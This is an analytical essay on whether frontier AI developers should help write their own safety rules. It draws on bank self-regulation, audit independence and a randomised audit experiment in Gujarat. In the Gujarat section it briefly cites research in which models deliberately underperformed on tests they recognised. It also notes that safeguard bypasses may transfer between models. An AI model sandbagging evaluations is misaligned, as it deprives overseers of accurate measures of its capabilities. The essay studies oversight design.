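Companies that help draft a rule can easily hide a gain for themselves in technical detail. Suppose a rule says that a model may give dangerous instructions in no more than 5 percent of tests. A model that does so 1 percent of the time passes. But somebody who wants the instructions can keep asking, and if each attempt is independent, the chance of getting them at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. The same model would fail if the rule applied the 5 percent limit to series of 100 attempts instead of single attempts, and few legislators would notice the difference.

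The definition of a frontier model matters just as much, because it determines who the rules cover. Fortune (2026) reports that under Hassabis's plan, the industry-funded body would set the benchmarks that determine which models qualify. Even Thomas, who wants companies to help write the rules, concedes that established developers would try to shape the definition to their own advantage.

Regulators are probably better able to spot such gains than the argument assumes. Any competent engineer would see the problem with counting single attempts, and governments can hire engineers. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million, recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outsiders more often lack access to the models than expertise.

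Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows tools from bank regulation, includes a measure that counts the hours experts have spent trying to make a model misbehave, weighted by the experts' independence and access. Testers who can examine the model's internal workings get an access weight of 1, while those who can only send it questions get 0.2. So 1,000 hours by fully independent testers who can only send questions count as 200 hours. If a company's own team had full access and an independence weight of 0.3, its 1,000 hours would count as 300. The weights are placeholders, but they show that independence counts for little without access. Mehta notes that government institutes often get less access than the companies' own testers. A law could change that, but barring companies from the drafting would not.

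The premise that others bear much of the loss holds more firmly for AI than it did for banks. Bank shareholders lost a great deal in 2008, and Greenspan had expected the fear of such losses to keep banks careful. A company can lose no more than it is worth. If an AI company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, it could pay at most a tenth of it. Thomas argues that developers will give too little weight to lawsuits over a catastrophe because they could not pay the damages anyway.

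The premises about technical detail and public losses are good reasons to keep companies from deciding the rules, but weaker reasons to refuse a company's draft. If everyone knows who wrote it and independent staff can rewrite it, a draft is a detailed form of evidence. None of the premises justifies refusing the companies' data, and a regulator that did so would know even less.

Companies also can't be excluded completely, because they would still lobby legislators and could sue. *Governing AI Without Agencies* points out that companies can challenge an agency's rules when the rules first harm them, and that judges no longer have to defer to the agency's reading of the law. A company shut out of the drafting could first raise its technical objections in court, where the agency would be badly prepared to answer them. Opaque lobbying would probably continue alongside a self-regulator's formal,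 public process, though Thomas hopes the process would replace it. Stockbrokers, for example, belong to FINRA and still lobby Congress.

### The case for letting them in

Hadfield and Clark describe a "technical deficit" in governments, which struggle to turn general legal duties into engineering requirements, and a "democratic deficit" in industry standards, which leave private engineers making choices about values that voters should control. Most arguments for including companies address the technical deficit, but their supporters tend to treat them as if they also addressed the democratic one.

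**Knowledge.** Thomas distinguishes proprietary information, such as training data and test results, from tacit knowledge, the practical understanding that engineers never write down. A government can get proprietary information by law, much as regulators eventually made derivatives dealers report their trades. It can get tacit knowledge only from the people who have it, either by borrowing engineers from companies to help write tests, as Thomas proposes, or by hiring former employees. So the knowledge argument is decisive for letting companies give evidence and fairly good for letting them help with drafting. It does not justify giving them a vote, because a person can explain how a system works without having a say in how much risk the public should accept.

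*FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (Gruver, 2026) makes a broader version of the argument. Gruver, a retired Goldman Sachs partner, writes that the government that runs the post office isn't best suited to regulate financial markets, and that Franklin Roosevelt was wise to let markets police themselves in 1934 instead of nationalising the banks. But Roosevelt's law also created the SEC. Gruver adds that the leading AI companies prefer a government regulator, probably because it would protect them from new competitors. That preference fits OpenAI's wish to build on CAISI and Anthropic's proposal for an agency, but the two companies are now founding a private body with Google.

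Supporters of a self-regulator say that rules for AI must change within months. Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI changes faster than federal rule-making, so a body like FINRA may suit it, although a year earlier the Examiner had published an argument for abolishing such bodies. But Congress could give an agency the fast track that FINRA has for minor changes, and having industry write the rules doesn't guarantee speed, as the late standards for the EU's AI Act showed. The need for speed is a good reason to keep technical details out of statutes and let expert staff draft them, but it has little bearing on who should employ those staff.

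**Competition.** Thomas's original argument was that a binding rule would stop careful companies losing business to careless ones. That is a strong argument for having a rule, but it also applies to one written by a government. Letting the companies set the rule might even defeat its purpose, because each would be voting on a limit it would have to obey while racing the others. They might agree on a strict standard, or settle on whatever the least careful company already does.

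### What Steele, Wheeler and Paech recommend

Three writers on regulation addressed these questions in 2026, and none of them accepts self-regulation by itself.

Steele, a former Treasury official, wants regulation that does not entrench a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation* (2026) quotes his conclusion about AI: "Self-regulation can be a small part of a broader regulatory framework". Nuclear power shows what that small part might look like. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up a private body to hold one another to higher standards, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission still licenses and inspects every plant.

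*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that self-regulation depends on existing law. FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress as well as its own rules, and it has nearly a century of securities law behind it. No comparable federal law covers frontier AI, so a self-regulator would have only its members' standards to enforce. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency whose duties also cover competition and data protection. They cite the campaign group Better Markets, which doubts that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC overseeing it. That criticism is harsher than the record requires, since the SEC forced changes after the Nasdaq scandal, but it supports Steele's view that a self-regulator is only as good as the public authority above it.

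Steele's colleague Elizabeth Wilkins, who runs the Roosevelt Institute, puts more emphasis on who is missing from decisions about AI. *Fear Itself* (Wilkins, 2026) calls for workers and civil society to take part in them. This responds to the democratic deficit, which hiring more engineers would not address.

Tom Wheeler argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that AI companies need to make decisions in the public interest. He chaired the Federal Communications Commission, and his experience is more with technology companies than with banks. In an earlier article for Brookings, he warned against letting companies become "pseudo-governments" that make their own rules. His evidence was that digital platforms had persuaded governments to leave them alone for twenty years, while privacy suffered and a few companies came to dominate. That record is a good argument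 for having laws, but it is weaker evidence about who should draft them, because for most of those years there was hardly any law for the platforms to help draft.

Paech is less interested in who writes the rules than in whether regulators can see what they are regulating. Paech and Cohen, in *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a working paper for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, draw lessons from the financial crisis and the later growth of digital finance. The paper rests on eighteen case studies, according to a note from Paech's university. Three of its lessons bear directly on the drafting question:

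- **Visibility.** Before 2008, some $60 trillion of lending and similar business took place outside banks, where regulators could hardly see it. Paech concludes that governments must require companies to report before trouble starts.
- **Pace.** Regulators need permission to act on a forecast of harm, and to treat similar activities alike whatever companies call them, without waiting for a new statute.
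- **Cost.** The reforms after 2008 worked where governments paid for skilled supervisors and data systems. He expects digital regulation to cost at least as much.

If Paech is right, excluding companies is a poor substitute for giving the regulator more money, because a regulator that cannot check a company's draft probably could not write a better one. His case studies all come from finance, though, so they cannot show how much an AI regulator would need. He may also be too generous to finance when he praises the handling of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 as orderly and prepared in advance, in contrast to the chaos around Lehman. The authorities had procedures, but they also had to spend a weekend deciding to protect every deposit and creating a new lending programme for other banks.

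### Where finance and AI differ

AI strongly resembles pre-crisis finance in the areas where regulation broke down. In both, companies know more about their products than regulators do, they measure their own risks, and the outsiders who check them depend on them for money or access. Fewer people mention that AI models, like mortgage securities, could fail together. The securities all depended on house prices, and a technique that gets around one AI model's safeguards may work on similar models from other companies. Mehta complains that under most AI proposals, regulators would assess models one at a time, as supervisors mostly assessed banks before 2008.

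AI also differs from finance in at least four ways, and each difference changes how much the companies should be allowed to do.

**There are only a handful of companies.** This makes them easier to watch than FINRA's 3,000 brokers, as Thomas says, but it also makes it easier for them to act together and harder for anyone who judges them to stay independent. If one auditor worked for all six signatories of the White House accord, charged them equally and had no other clients, each would supply about 17 percent of its revenue, well above the SEC's 10 percent limit for rating agencies. On balance, the small number favors close supervision over a body that depends on its members' goodwill.

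**There is no settled way to measure what an AI model can do.** Bank capital rules could at least refer to defaults, which anyone can count afterwards. Writing AI rules therefore takes more help from the people who build the systems, but it also gives them more room to choose a convenient test. The Council on Foreign Relations paper proposes certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than single test results. This is a sensible start, but it shares a weakness with the SEC's examinations of rating agencies, because a company can comply fully with a bad procedure.

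**Governments share no goal comparable to financial stability.** Thomas avoids part of the problem by limiting his self-regulator to catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, which the companies say they fear and nearly everyone wants to prevent. People will still disagree about how much delay is worth a given reduction in risk, and elected governments should make that choice. The lack of a shared goal is therefore a reason not to let companies decide, but it hardly affects whether they should supply evidence. A single government's choice may also have limited effect. Koonin, who is sceptical of regulating AI development at all, argues that no jurisdiction can control the research alone because dozens of countries and hundreds of institutions can do it.

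**Money cannot repair some of the harms.** Deposit insurance can repay a bank's customers, and governments can lend to stop a panic, but nobody can compensate people who have died in an epidemic. Regulators therefore have to act before a model's release, when the developer may hold most of the evidence. That makes it more important for companies to disclose what they know, but it also makes it more dangerous to let a company waiting to launch a product decide whether the evidence is good enough.

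### Auditors in Gujarat

The closest thing to a direct test of letting companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from factories in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required the state's most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollution in the plant's air and wastewater. To keep the auditors honest, the court required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years and limited them to 15 plants a year. Teams that filed false reports risked losing their certificate, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

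These safeguards did not work, and the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. A full audit cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, but plants paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors probably did not take all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants that had to file such audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly moved about half to a new system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

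- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly with a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

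The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers secretly had the colleges repeat readings at some of these plants too, and found that auditors had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for fine particles in the air, when 59 percent did, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the study. Auditors reported most plants as just below the limit, which attracts less attention than an implausibly clean result.

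Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants that had not hired them. Dishonest firms were therefore not the main problem, and a regulator that replaced them would probably have had the same trouble with the new ones.

Pollution also fell at plants under the new system. Six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28 percent. The dirtiest plants cut pollution most. Accurate reports mattered because the regulator was ready to act on them. It already used harsh penalties for large breaches, and had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

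The experiment tested all four parts together, so it cannot show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor who hoped to be rehired might be lenient despite the checks. They found some non-randomised evidence that the accuracy payments helped further. They warn that the results may not apply to other sectors, but J-PAL thinks an adapted version would probably work elsewhere.

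Under the White House accord, AI companies hire their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. An Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to do much the same. Anthropic's proposal to assign auditors at random is much closer to Gujarat's reformed system.

The Gujarat reform would be hard to copy for AI, mainly because of the repeat readings. In Gujarat, two people with the same equipment could measure the same chimney within days of each other and expect similar answers. Two skilled teams testing an AI model may get different answers because one is better at drawing out what the model can do. The plants also knew when an auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. With AI, the model itself can cause a similar problem, as Mehta cites research in which models deliberately performed badly on tests they recognised. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms at work in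 the first year, whereas few organisations can test a frontier model. The central fund and a rule that a company can't dismiss its auditor would both be easy to copy.

The politics may be the hardest part to copy. The regulator approved changes to its scheme in 2012 and rewrote it in 2015 to include random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, published by 3ie, which funded the evaluation, credits an unusual history of court supervision and citizen activism, and the view, shared even by industry, that the old audits were useless. AI companies have only just begun to hire auditors and have not yet reached that view of their own audits.

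### Remedies that stop short of exclusion

Assigned auditors would improve the measurements, but somebody still has to write the standards that auditors apply. Other remedies address different weaknesses in how those standards are written.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors, paid centrally | Auditors no longer need the company's goodwill | Who writes the standard |
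| Published drafts and meetings | Outsiders can see who proposed what | Whether anyone has time to respond |
| Public-interest advocates | Somebody is paid to argue against the companies | The advocates' access to models |
| Better-paid public experts | The regulator can check a draft or write its own | Whether its leaders want to act |
| Cooling-off periods | Officials can't go straight to a company they oversaw | A shared outlook, and loyalty to old employers |

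The least expensive safeguard is to publish drafts and records of meetings. If companies had been required to disclose any legal text they gave to legislators or regulators, members of Congress would have known that Citigroup had supplied the swaps bill's wording. But disclosure only helps people who have time to use it, and publishing records of the Volcker rule meetings did not stop the industry from dominating them. Some AI tests must also stay secret, because a published test for biological weapons knowledge could help someone acquire that knowledge. The Council on Foreign Relations paper suggests publishing a rating, giving the company the detailed findings in confidence, and classifying only the details that would help an attacker.

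Public-interest advocates provide the opposition missing from those meetings, as Omarova's Public Interest Council was meant to do for finance. The idea has worked on a smaller scale. Many American states pay an official to argue for consumers when electricity companies want to raise prices, and the economists Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that regulators allowed the companies lower returns where such an official took part. For AI, the Council on Foreign Relations paper would reserve seats for public-interest groups and allied governments, and protect funding for research into effects on privacy and other rights. Advocates would also need technical staff and security clearances as well as lawyers, because a seat without staff would probably change little.

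The best argument for letting industry draft the rules is that government lacks expertise, and hiring better-paid public experts would do the most to weaken it. Stein (2024) compared auditing in nine industries and concluded that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI effectively. At Thomas's rate of $1 million a year each, 300 of them would cost $300 million, less than a quarter of FINRA's budget. Britain's institute has found that many would accept less. Congress may never pay such salaries, as Thomas expects, but it would also have to pass a law to create his self-regulator. Choosing between the two proposals is therefore partly a guess about which law would be easier to pass. Expertise alone is also not enough, since the Federal Reserve had plenty of economists and still did not use its power over mortgages.

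The case for cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before taking a job with a company they regulated, is more doubtful. Jess Cornaggia and colleagues found in 2016 that rating analysts gave more generous ratings to companies that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that SEC lawyers who left to defend companies against the SEC had, if anything, been tougher while at the agency. Lawyers impress future employers by winning cases, while analysts may do so by being agreeable, and evaluators who judge a single company's model are more like the analysts.

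A long ban would also make recruitment harder. Most people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer or could easily do so, and an engineer who would be barred from industry for two years afterwards may never take the public job. The Council on Foreign Relations paper proposes reducing the temptation to leave for a developer by making evaluation a career in itself, with conflict-of-interest rules, stable jobs and scholarships that students repay through public service, as the intelligence agencies already do. Evaluators could also be banned for a short time from joining a company whose model they have just tested, which would still let them work for other developers.
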